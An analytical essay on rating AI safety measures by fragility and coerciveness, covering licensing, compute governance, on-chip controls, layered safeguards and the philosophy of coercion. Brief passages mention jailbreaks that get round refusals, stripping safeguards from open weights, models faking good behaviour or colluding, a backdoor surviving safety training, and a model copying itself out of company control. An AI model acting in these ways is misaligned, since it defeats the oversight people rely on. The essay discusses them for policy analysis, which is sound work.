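# Fragility and Coerciveness: Two Separate Ways AI Safety Measures Can Fail

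## Two ways a safety measure can fail

An AI safety measure is any law, technical safeguard or programme adopted to reduce the risk of serious harm from artificial intelligence. It can fail in two separate ways. It can stop working because someone finds a way round it, the technology changes, or the politicians who backed it lose interest. Or it can keep working, but only because a government, company or international body has gained a degree of power over other people that is dangerous in itself.

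Fragility is how easily a measure stops protecting, whether through attack, evasion, technical change or loss of political support. Coerciveness is how much a measure depends on centralized power to compel, forbid or monitor people. A measure can have either fault, both or neither. Writers on AI policy disagree about whether the two tend to occur together in practice.

### Models, weights and compute

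A model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as text, an image or code. Programmers train a model instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. They run it on very large amounts of data while an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce its mistakes. The weights are numbers that set how strongly each part of the model's network affects the next. For practical purposes, anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware to run them has the model.

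Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models, as well as the specialised chips and data centres that supply it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Regulators find compute attractive as a point of control partly because few organisations can afford that much of it and because chips are physical objects that an inspector can count.

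After training a model, the developer decides who gets the weights. It can keep them private and let customers send requests over the internet, so it can watch for abuse, change the rules or cut a user off. Or it can publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Bengio and colleagues say open release has real benefits, above all for researchers and smaller organisations that could never afford to train such a model themselves. They also stress that nobody can undo a release. Copies stay in circulation, a user with some skill can retrain a copy until its safeguards are gone, and the developer cannot see what happens on a private machine.

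### The harms and the measures

The measures address three kinds of harm. The most familiar is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to hurt others. According to Bengio and colleagues, criminal groups and attackers with links to states already use general-purpose AI in their cyber operations, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. This can happen without a malicious user. The third is the seizure of power by people who do control AI. For instance, a government might use AI to make its own removal impossible, or a company's leaders might no longer need to answer to any government.

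Many defences against misuse and loss of control could also help someone seize power, because they work by putting AI more firmly under somebody's control. *The Alignment Trap*, an essay on an online forum, argues that any sufficiently powerful organisation could use the control mechanisms that technical safety work produces, so it matters who the controller is. If misuse and loss of control were the only dangers, a measure's coerciveness would be a drawback to weigh against its benefits, like expense or delay. But because seizure of power is also a danger, coerciveness is itself a safety concern, and a coercive measure can add to the risks its supporters want to reduce.

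Proposals against these harms are numerous, but most of the debate concerns five kinds of measure.

- A refusal is a model's trained or enforced behaviour of declining a dangerous request, so that a person who asks for help with a weapon gets none.
- Licensing obliges a developer to obtain official permission before it trains or releases a model, which gives an agency the chance to stop a dangerous one before the public has it.
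- Compute governance starts earlier, with a government limiting who may buy advanced chips or placing duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power.
- An on-chip control is a mechanism inside the chip that reports on, limits or stops its use, so that the rule travels with the hardware wherever a buyer takes it.
- Defensive technology leaves the AI as it is and makes the targets harder to hurt, for example through better-secured software or the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

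### Four combinations

Burglary is a convenient example because everyone knows the problem and the aim is the same in every case. The table gives one way to protect a town's houses for each combination of the two failures.

| | Needs little centralized power | Needs much centralized power |
|---|---|---|
| **Breaks easily** | A sign on each gate that asks strangers to keep out | A law that makes every household leave a spare key at the police station, so that officers can check on the house |
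| **Holds up well** | A good lock on every front door | Guards on every street who may stop and search anyone |

The sign gives nobody power over anybody, and the first burglar to ignore it defeats it. The spare keys are worse than the sign on both counts. Every household has to comply, the police can walk into any home, and one theft from the key cupboard gives a thief access to every home in town. Guards on every street might end burglary, but they can search residents for any reason, and the next mayor inherits the guards. A lock can fail too, but a burglar who picks one gets into only one house, and no neighbour gains power over another.

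Each cell also has a more serious historical example. After the physicist Leo Szilard saw in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, he tried to persuade colleagues not to publish work on the subject. His appeal corresponds to the sign on the gate. Bostrom (2019) points out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that such an appeal will not persuade many scientists unless it gives reasons, but giving them spreads the dangerous idea further.

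The American government's campaign against encryption software, which reached its height in the 1990s, looks more like the spare keys. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) recall in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that officials imposed export controls, proposed compulsory "backdoors" that would let the state read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters responded by printing the source code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Although the government had sought large powers, court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions.

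Control of nuclear weapons has held up much better. Bostrom, writing in 2019, counted nine states with nuclear weapons and no non-state group believed to have ever possessed one, and he partly credited treaties and anti-proliferation work. But this control has required a great deal of power. Kapoor and Narayanan list an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and they think the effort was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Still, most of this coercion falls on governments, and a regime that had to police every laboratory and home would be far more coercive.

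Ordinary software security is the nearest counterpart to the lock on the front door. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, when worms began to spread across the internet and cause billions of dollars of damage, the main response was to improve browsers and operating systems, patch flaws faster and pay people who reported them. Nobody restricted access to computers. They admit that the change was painful, and that for a time fifteen-year-olds could knock leading shopping sites offline. A measure can be neither fragile nor coercive and still leave much harm unprevented, particularly in its early years.

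### What a score for effectiveness leaves out

Analysts who compare proposals for governing AI usually ask whether each would work. In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) examined the assumptions behind five American proposals. They asked which risks matter, who should oversee the most advanced AI, who would carry out the tasks, and whether the proposed tools would "actually achieve the proposal's objectives". These questions are sensible, but an analyst can answer all of them without learning what else an overseer could do with the powers it receives.

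Suppose two measures are equally effective, each stopping nine in ten AI-assisted attacks on hospitals in its first year. One pays hospitals to repair their software. The other lets an agency inspect what customers run in any data centre and shut the centre down.

Now suppose that somebody steals a powerful model and runs it abroad, where the agency has no authority. The agency's success rate may collapse within weeks, while the repaired software stays as secure as it was. The agency is more fragile than the repaired software, and a careful analyst could account for this in the score by averaging over possible futures. Suppose instead that nothing goes wrong technically, but a new director uses the agency's powers to shut down an opposition newspaper's servers. The agency still stops nine in ten attacks. Averaging can't account for the damage to the newspaper, because the score measures only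 progress towards protecting hospitals. A stronger agency might even score better while becoming more dangerous to the newspaper.

In the extreme case, the measure never fails. An example would be a chip that stops working unless an official body renews its permission. Suppose that for twenty years nobody defeats the mechanism and no official abuses it, so it is fully effective by any test. During that time it has also created latent power, which is power that a measure does not use in normal operation but that a later authority could use. A government that took office in the twenty-first year could silence universities or cripple a rival party's computers by withholding the permission. It would not have to build anything and might not need a new law. The harder the mechanism is to defeat, the less the victims could do about it.

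In the blog post *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj argues that strict control over the resources AI depends on would carry a substantial risk of permanent authoritarian rule, especially if governments introduced it while democracy was already in retreat. The blogger's personal view is that this danger probably exceeds the one the controls address. But Bostrom supposes that even people who deeply distrust state surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. A high coerciveness rating therefore doesn't rule a measure out. The risk it represents has to be weighed against the risk the measure removes, and a single score doesn't allow that comparison.

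### Where the pieces come from

The two halves of this scheme have different origins. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued in 2019 that to be able to survive inventions that make mass destruction easy, the world would in general need far stronger preventive policing and global governance than exist today, though he left open whether any such invention will be made. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed in a 2023 essay and its sequel, *d/acc* (2025), that people should speed up technologies that favour defence without handing more power to central authorities, since in his view "the center is often itself the source of risk".

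The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor supplied much of the vocabulary of fragility in their criticism of nonproliferation, the policy of limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they objected that the policy creates single points of failure and would need ever harsher enforcement as AI becomes cheaper to build. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan called nonproliferation "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint, a stage that an activity must pass through and where an authority can control it.

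None of these works rates measures on fragility and coerciveness together. The combined scheme is a synthesis of them, and they support different conclusions. Bostrom's argument suggests that reliable protection may require centralized power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that, for AI, trying to centralize power in this way would greatly reduce liberty and the protection would still fail.

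## How to rate how easily a measure breaks

A fragility rating is a forecast of how likely a measure is to stop protecting people over some period. A measure can fail for several unrelated reasons, and strength against one often doesn't help against another. For example, a chip control that no hacker can defeat may still disappear after an election. It therefore makes sense to assess each kind of failure separately, using something measurable for each.

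### Five ways to fail

Deliberate attack is the most familiar way for a measure to break. Somebody wants what the measure forbids and sets out to defeat it, perhaps by stealing a model's weights or tampering with a chip. A rating should measure how much money, time and skill a bypass takes. It should give separate figures for the first bypass and later ones, because some attacks are hard to invent but easy to copy. An expert may need days to find a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals), but a stranger can then paste it in seconds. An attack that takes a laboratory a week per chip spreads much more slowly.

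Actors can evade a measure while leaving it intact, as when a developer moves to a country without the rule or a buyer uses a middleman. The share of relevant actors that the measure covers is a useful figure here, but it can mislead. If twenty organisations could build a dangerous model and a licensing law binds nineteen, coverage is 95%, but the twentieth can still publish the model's weights for anyone to use. The same gap matters far less for a measure that only aims to reduce a total, such as the number of frauds. Analysts should also check coverage again after the rule takes effect, since the people with the most reason to avoid it are the most likely to move.

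A third quantity is the time until technical change makes a measure obsolete, which can happen without anyone attacking it. Suppose a safeguard works only because a dangerous project costs $100 million, and will stop working when the cost falls to $1 million. If the cost halves every year, the safeguard will last about 6.6 years, because 2 to the power 6.6 is roughly 100. If the cost halves every six months, it will last about 3.3 years. Legal limits expressed in amounts of compute can become obsolete in the same way.

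The people who run a measure also make mistakes. An agency with three specialists and a two-week deadline may approve a model that it should have stopped. An evaluator can measure how often this happens by planting known cases, such as fifty models with hidden dangerous abilities, and counting how many the inspectors approve.

Safety measures can also be rated by the chance that they will be politically repealed in a given year. Joe Biden issued his main executive order on AI safety on 30 October 2023. Donald Trump revoked it 448 days later, on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

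The legal form of a measure gives a first estimate of this chance. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades policies by legal force. From weakest to strongest, the grades are strategy papers, voluntary guidelines, soft tools such as purchasing conditions, binding regulations or executive orders, and comprehensive statutes. But the grades describe only how firmly a policy binds people now. An executive order gets the same grade as a binding regulation, although a new president can quickly cancel it.

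*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of how governments protect the public from AI, argues that a legal instrument's form decides how long its protection lasts, and that statutes are slow to arrive but durable. Its own examples do not entirely fit this pattern. The European Union legislated duties for high-risk AI, then passed an amending regulation that postponed those for stand-alone systems until 2 December 2027. Some American executive measures outlasted the administrations that introduced them. A rater should start from the legal form, then ask who wants the measure gone and how many separate bodies would have to agree to remove it. In June 2026, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that American states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president warned them not to. Many state laws are harder to undo than one order, unless Congress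 overrides them all at once.

### Slow, sudden and unnoticed failure

A rule usually erodes gradually, which leaves time to revise it. Repeal is sudden, but people hear about it and can look for a substitute. A sudden failure that nobody notices, such as the secret theft of a model's weights, is the worst case because everyone keeps relying on a protection that no longer exists.

How long a safeguard stays broken depends on how quickly operators detect the break. Suppose a safeguard works for five years on average before it breaks, and operators repair it as soon as they find out. If they take a month to find out, it is out of action about 1.6% of the time. If they take two years, it is out of action 2 ÷ (5 + 2), or 29%, of the time. Building the safeguard to last ten years instead of five would cut that to 17%, while testing it often enough to catch a break within three months would cut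 it to about 5%. Regular testing can therefore reduce downtime more than stronger construction, but it can't help where repair is impossible, such as after model weights are stolen.

### The chance of lasting

A safeguard that lasts five years on average has a yearly failure rate of one in five, or 0.2. If the rate stays constant, the chance that a measure survives for t years is

P(survival) = exp(−rt)

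where r is the yearly rate and exp(−rt) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −rt. The formula comes from treating each year as a great many short moments, each with the same tiny chance of failure, and multiplying together the chances of getting through them. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the reliability handbook of the US standards agency, adds that the average life is 1/r and the median life about 0.693/r.

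| Yearly rate r | Survives 5 years | Survives 10 years | Survives 20 years | Median life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 90% | 82% | 67% | 35 years |
| 0.05 | 78% | 61% | 37% | 14 years |
| 0.10 | 61% | 37% | 14% | 7 years |
| 0.30 | 22% | 5% | 0.2% | 2.3 years |

If any one of several independent dangers would end a measure, their rates add up. For example, a measure with yearly rates of 0.02 for attack, 0.03 for obsolescence and 0.15 for repeal has a total rate of 0.20 and a 37% chance of surviving five years. Removing the danger of attack would raise that chance only to 41%, while halving the rate of repeal would raise it to 54%. For this measure, time would be better spent winning over the opposition party than preventing attacks, which engineers naturally work on.

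A constant rate is a strong assumption. According to NIST, it suits the long middle part of a product's life, after early defects are gone and before wear begins. A new law may still have many early defects, and a safeguard that depends on high costs becomes more likely to fail as those costs drop. International bodies also end at a higher rate during wars than in quiet decades, so estimates of how long a treaty will last have to allow for war. The handbook's remedy is to split time into periods and give each its own rate. If the rate of repeal is 0.02 per year for three ordinary years and 0.30 in the year after an election, the measure has a 94% chance of lasting the first three years but only a 70% chance of lasting all four.

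A good record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because more than a third of measures would last five years even at a failure rate of 0.2 per year.

### What a layer is worth

Designers rarely rely on one safeguard. A company might train its model to refuse dangerous requests, run a second program that screens the answers, and have staff review suspicious accounts. Engineers call this defence in depth, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that everyone recommends it but "nobody says what a layer is worth". If the layers fail independently, the sum is simple. An attempt succeeds only when every layer misses it, so its chance of success is the product of their miss rates:

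P(success) = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Three layers that each miss 10% of attempts let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

If there is also a 5% chance of a shared cause that defeats all three layers, such as a disguise that gets past the model, the screening program and the staff, an attack's chance of success becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%. That is some fifty times higher. A fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce it only to 5.01%, while halving the chance of the shared cause would reduce it to 2.6%.

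Even 0.1% can be too high, because attackers can try again. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of success on each attempt. If p is 0.1%, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. The layers together could miss no more than about one attempt in 100,000 to keep that chance below 1%. If p is 5.1%, the attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within fourteen attempts. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so these figures may understate the risk, although a defender can partly offset this by banning people after a few suspicious attempts.

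### Evidence that safeguards fail together

The 5% in that example is invented, and the size of a shared weakness is hard to know in advance. Nuclear engineers have allowed for such weaknesses for decades. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, says experience shows that defects that could affect several backup components at once often contribute substantially to the risk.

Software offers a more exact test. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers, running 48 programs on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures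 were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Redundancy still helped, as grouping the programs in threes and following the majority reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit from voting across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five versions of a program raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the versions had failed independently. When one model wrote all the versions, that share fell below 30%.

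Majority voting and a stack of safeguards both rely on independence, although a stack needs only one alarm. Many of the safeguards on AI are also AI models, and their errors can be correlated. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten forecasting agents built on the same model had errors that correlated at about 0.68. By the usual formula for the effective number of independent sources, N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation, those ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors.

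*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that such figures depend on what the researcher counts as independent. Two models that both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will look correlated even if they have nothing else in common. That is a fair objection to calling the models copies of each other, but stacked safeguards are still vulnerable if the same hard cases get past every layer, because attackers will look for those cases.

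### Do alignment techniques share weaknesses?

Alignment techniques are ways of training or designing AI systems to behave as people intend. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked whether these techniques would fail under the same conditions. They used the existing literature to judge whether each of seven conditions gave each of seven techniques a non-negligible chance of failing.

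Three of the techniques are easy to add to current training. Developers can train a model on people's ratings of its answers (human feedback), on another AI's ratings (AI feedback), or on a weaker supervisor's imperfect guidance, in the hope that the model surpasses the supervisor (weak-to-strong training). In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In amplification, a person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs and uses the combined result to train a stronger one. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

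| Condition | Techniques it could defeat, according to Dung and Mai |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the technique's cost in money or performance | Amplification, Scientist AI; unclear for debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; unclear for Scientist AI |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
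| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; unclear for Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models apply their training in dangerous ways in new situations | All except Scientist AI |

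The three techniques that reduce performance only slightly have nearly the same weaknesses. Every condition that could defeat human feedback could also defeat the other two, so using all three adds little protection when human feedback fails. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because only dangerous generalisation clearly threatens both. But Dung and Mai knew of no case of anyone building debate into a highly capable general-purpose system. Amplification and Scientist AI have few weaknesses in theory, but both reduce performance so much that companies in a race are unlikely to adopt them. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might adopt them instead.

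These are judgements, and the paper contains no new experiment. A slight weakness and a near-certain failure get the same mark, so nobody can calculate a correlation from the table. Some marks are also debatable. The table lists amplification as vulnerable to neither faked good behaviour nor collusion, but the paper's text says the AIs working on separate subtasks may be prone to either. The general worry does have some experimental support. The authors cite a 2024 study in which several standard safety training methods together failed to remove a hidden trigger for bad behaviour from a model.

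A mediocre safeguard with different weaknesses can add more protection than a good one with the same weaknesses as the existing layers. Suppose one of the three layers with a 5% shared cause is replaced by a layer that misses 30% of attempts but is immune to that cause. The chance that an attempt succeeds is now 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or about 1.8%. The system lets through roughly a third as much as before, even though the new layer misses three times as many attempts as the one it replaced. Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some methods in reserve, so that developers can switch if a new problem appears.

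### Fragile institutions

The organisations that operate the layers can also be a shared weakness. Leading AI companies publish policies that set out what they will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) credits the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear internal triggers, named decision-makers and firm promises to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. But the policies concentrate on prevention and cover each type of hazard separately. They have no explicit plan for a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety procedures, or for a model that copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to improve itself. The companies, cloud providers and government agencies involved may first discuss their response after such an incident has begun.

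A policy can also weaken while it remains in force. Mengesha notes that Anthropic allowed for lowering its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without such safeguards. One reason for such a clause is that one company's restraint achieves less when a rival has none. But if several companies adopted it, a single careless competitor could lead all of them to loosen their safeguards, so the safeguards would share a political cause of failure.

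Monitoring tends to decay as well. It needs steady money, careful data collection and specialist staff, and without them it shrinks to periodic check-ins that give no early warning. Managers then see little value in it and have even less reason to fund it. False alarms create pressure to relax the standards, and missed alarms let harm build up unseen. Mengesha blames incentives, since a company bears the cost of preparations that benefit everyone, and proposes a public registry where companies and agencies would file their plans for given scenarios so that others could find the gaps before a crisis. The argument rests on comparisons with nuclear safety and pandemic planning. It gives a rater good reasons to look for institutional decay, but Mengesha doesn't estimate how often company policies fail, so the rater has no rate to put in the survival formula.

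### Five questions for rating fragility

Since one kind of failure is enough to end a measure's protection, its rating should be based on the worst answer, not the average. Fragility is low if no answer indicates a likely failure within ten years, high if any answer indicates one within about two years, and medium otherwise.

1. How much does it cost to defeat the measure, and how much does it cost the next person to copy the method?
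2. What share of the relevant actors does it cover, and how easily can people move outside its reach?
3. How many years will it take for cheaper or different technology to make it obsolete?
4. How often do the people who run it make serious mistakes, and how likely is it each year that someone with authority will repeal or weaken it?
5. What single event could defeat all its layers together, and how soon would anyone notice?

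## How to rate how much coercion a measure needs, and how to compare measures on both ratings

Although engineers can test how easily a chip control breaks, nobody can test what a future government will do with it, so a coerciveness rating has to describe what officials could do under a measure, to whom, and who could stop them. Philosophers disagree about which kinds of power count as coercion, and the definition a rater chooses changes the scores of several AI measures.

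### Threats, force and unused power

Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion in its plain sense as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, which makes it different from persuasion and manipulation. Much of the modern debate starts from a narrower account that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry sets out his conditions in simplified form. The coercer wants to keep someone from doing something, and tells them that doing it will bring a consequence that makes it less attractive than holding back. The person believes this and holds back, partly to avoid the consequence.

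Suppose an agency threatens to fine a developer $50 million for releasing an untested model. If the developer believes the threat and delays the release partly to avoid the fine, the agency has coerced it. But if the developer releases the model and pays, the agency has only attempted coercion under Nozick's account. This makes the account hard to use for rating measures, because a rater has to judge a law before anyone has obeyed or defied it.

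Nozick also left out direct force. If a chip stops working unless an official body renews its permission, nobody has to threaten the user, because the forbidden computation is impossible. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, calls accounts like Nozick's the "pressure" approach and argues instead that people coerce when they use an ability to enforce their decisions about what others do, typically through force, violence or threats of them. This definition covers physical prevention as well as standing threats such as the criminal law. It suits a rating better because it depends on the enforcer's power, not on how one person responded.

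Whether coercion is wrong by definition matters too. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a task. This is an offer if we compare it with what usually happens, but a threat if we compare it with how anyone ought to treat a person. Alan Wertheimer preferred the moral comparison and held that a threat coerces people only if it would leave them worse off than they ought to be and gives them no reasonable choice but to comply. William Edmundson pointed out that just punishment doesn't leave wrongdoers worse off than they ought to be, so just laws are not coercive on this definition.

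A rater can't use a definition like that, because the rating is meant to help people decide whether a measure is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a practical reason for keeping the two questions separate. A state can use the same tools to catch murderers or to drive a minority from its homes, so it is worth keeping track of those tools even while a decent government has them.

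Power can affect people even when no one uses it. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) describes people as dominated when someone else can interfere in their choices more or less at will. His example is an employee whose boss could fire them for speaking out about politics. Even if the boss lets the employee say anything at election time, the employee is still speaking only with the boss's permission.

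Pettit distinguishes a power that someone already has, such as latent power, from a power that someone might acquire. If a body must renew every chip's permission, that body can switch off a newspaper's computers today. With ordinary chips, no such switch exists, though a future government might order manufacturers to add one. Both possibilities are worrying in proportion to how likely they are. But Pettit counts only the existing switch as domination, and he objects to it even if its owner will probably never use it.

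Critics reply that the idea is too broad because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), it covers gentle giants who could overpower their neighbours and devoted carers who could injure their patients. Dorothea Gädeke argues in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* that a bare capacity to interfere is either far too broad a test or amounts to actual interference. One answer is to ask what a person could do without penalty. By that test, a carer who would go to prison for abuse has much less power than one whom nobody checks.

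A rater can apply that answer to AI measures by looking beyond an agency's legal powers to the courts, legislators and journalists who could expose or punish misuse. The agency's promise to behave well should count for little, since Pettit and his allies deny that self-restraint by the powerful reduces domination.

### Coercion, centralization and surveillance

A company's refusal policy is highly centralized, because a few employees decide what a model will refuse to do for millions of people. But it threatens no one, since a user who is refused keeps their money and liberty and can try another model. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI companies still dominate their users, because the companies hold unaccountable power to influence users whether or not they interfere. That is a good reason to rate refusals above zero for coercion. The power is greater when users have no comparable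 model to turn to, and greater still when a government dictates the refusals and punishes companies that omit any.

A legal duty can be coercive without being centralized. Vitalik Buterin suggests making the owners of computers and other equipment liable for the damage if an AI takes over their machines and uses them to cause a catastrophe. This is coercive because a court could seize an owner's money. But no central office would tell owners how to secure their machines, and no single official could easily turn the rule against a political rival.

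Surveillance can occur without either, as when a city tests its sewage for viruses and orders nobody to do anything. It can also be a side effect of a rule that doesn't mention it. Buterin prefers to put liability as close as possible to the person using an AI, partly because he fears that other arrangements would push companies to check their customers' identities and monitor them.

The three often occur together because enforcement requires information. The philosopher Gideon Yaffe observed that coercers generally track whether their victims comply and adjust their threats accordingly. A ban on training large models has little force if nobody can find out who is training one. The amount of monitoring needed depends on the activity, since watching twenty data centres is far less intrusive than watching every home computer.

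The coerciveness rating counts only centralized power. A measure scores high when one body makes the rule, watches for breaches and punishes them. Liability enforced by many separate courts therefore scores low, even though every philosopher quoted above except Edmundson would probably call it coercive. A voluntary refusal policy also scores low, because it compels nobody.

### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

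In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan propose three marks of an "extraordinary" government intervention.

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harm that officials expect and nobody has yet demonstrated.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A ban on releasing a model, for example, falls on its developer and honest users as well as on criminals.
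- It bypasses normal governance through emergency declarations, executive orders or other unilateral action.

They treat these as a spectrum. An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three marks, but each one raises the standard of justification it should meet. They think precaution is sometimes right, but harder to defend when a less restrictive alternative could deal with the same risk. They place voluntary testing before release fairly low on the scale, and call American export controls on chips "modest" because countries routinely restrict sensitive exports.

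One of their historical cases shows how redrafting can move a law along this scale. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that, in its first draft, would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime through their instructions, rather than anyone who published such material.

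The marks are a better guide to how unusual an intervention is than to how much power it creates. Suppose a legislature responds to real attacks by spending a year in open debate and then letting the police read everyone's messages. That law has only one of the marks, which is that it restricts innocent people. An emergency order that closes one laboratory for a week could have all three, yet it would create much less lasting power. Rating coerciveness therefore also requires asking about the power itself.

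### How much power a measure creates

The scope of monitoring is the easiest part to describe. A rater can ask how many people the monitoring covers, what is recorded about them and how long the records are kept. A rule that makes ten companies store every customer's questions reveals far more about people's private lives than one that makes them report their total computing power.

Official discretion takes more care to rate. Pettit distinguishes three ways a state can dominate its citizens. It may be able to stop them leaving, to treat similar people differently, or to impose whatever uniform rules it likes. AI policy could involve any of these powers. Kapoor and Narayanan ask whether supporters of strong controls would restrict the movement of leading AI researchers between countries, which would be an example of the first. A licensing office has the second if it can reject one company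 and approve an identical rival.

Good design can remove one of these powers and leave another. Buterin describes industrial AI chips that would run only if three international bodies signed a permission every week. Each signature would apply to all the chips at once, so there would be no practical way to authorize only some of them. Nobody could use the system to disable only the opposition's computers, but the bodies could still stop everyone's.

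Pettit also offers a test for official decisions. People who lose should have good reason to think that they had bad luck, and that the system, working properly, would have produced the same result without any hostility towards them. If a developer's model fails a published test, the developer can check whether rival models had to pass it too, but there is no such reassurance when an official finds a model "contrary to the national interest".

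A measure's reversibility depends on both whether the legal power can be repealed and what remains afterwards. A legislature can repeal a surveillance law in a day, but the databases, equipment and trained staff will still exist. Expiry dates help, but governments often omit them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the V-Dem Institute (2020), which measures democracy around the world, tracked seven types of violation of democratic standards in emergency responses, including missing time limits, abusive enforcement and limits on the legislature. The New Statesman (2021) reported that 35.4% of countries had set no clearly defined time limit for their restrictions, and that abusive enforcement had occurred in 48%.

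To judge latent power, a rater can ask what the worst plausible government could do with the measure if it took office tomorrow, without passing a new law or building anything. Buterin argues that merely having the ability to pause AI computing would do little harm to developers until a crisis came. He may be right about their business, but on Pettit's account they would already depend on the goodwill of whoever could order the pause.

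These points and the three marks make a checklist of seven questions.

1. Does the measure restrict people before anyone has demonstrated the harm, although a milder alternative exists?
2. How heavily does it burden people who are not responsible for the harm?
3. Do officials impose it outside the normal process of making law?
4. How many people does it monitor, and how closely?
5. How freely can officials choose whom to restrict and what to forbid, and who can overrule them?
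6. How soon could a legislature or court end it, and what would remain?
7. What could a hostile successor do with it without a new law or new equipment?

Coerciveness is low if no answer goes well beyond ordinary regulation. It is high if at least three answers do, or if a hostile successor could use the measure to disable opponents before anyone could intervene. Otherwise it is medium.

### If every law is coercive

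One objection to this checklist is that all regulation rests on force. The New Rambler's *Coercion and the Law*, a review of a book by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, reports his view that law is distinctive because it uses force to make people comply. Even a grant to help hospitals repair their software comes from taxes, and people who refuse to pay taxes may go to prison. If every public measure is coercive, a yes-or-no rating of coercion can't distinguish between them.

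Some philosophers dispute the premise that all laws are coercive. Joseph Raz argued that law needs the right authority behind it, but not force, to count as law. Robert Hughes argues that a state may be entitled to make some laws that it isn't entitled to enforce. A rater doesn't have to settle this. Even if all laws are coercive, some need much more power than others, and the rating can measure how far a proposal goes beyond ordinary regulation.

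Restaurant hygiene inspection is a convenient benchmark for rating coercion. An inspector can enter a kitchen, check it against published rules and close it if it is dirty, and the owner can appeal. The rules are somewhat precautionary, since an inspector can act before a customer falls ill. But the burden falls on the person who runs the kitchen, inspectors don't monitor the diners, and a malicious government could do only limited damage with these powers. An AI agency with similar powers over developers would get a low coercion rating. It would get a higher one if it could also read users' conversations or ban a model without giving reasons.

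Comparing measures with ordinary regulation also avoids the assumption that nobody holds power where there is no law. Pettit argues that people need law to protect them from domination by employers, companies and each other. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies Pettit's idea to AI companies' voluntary safety commitments and gives the commitments the worst possible grade for non-domination. They compel nobody outside the companies, but the companies can revise them alone, and the people affected by the companies' decisions have no practical way to object. A law that gave those people a right of appeal might increase the state's power and still leave them less dominated overall.

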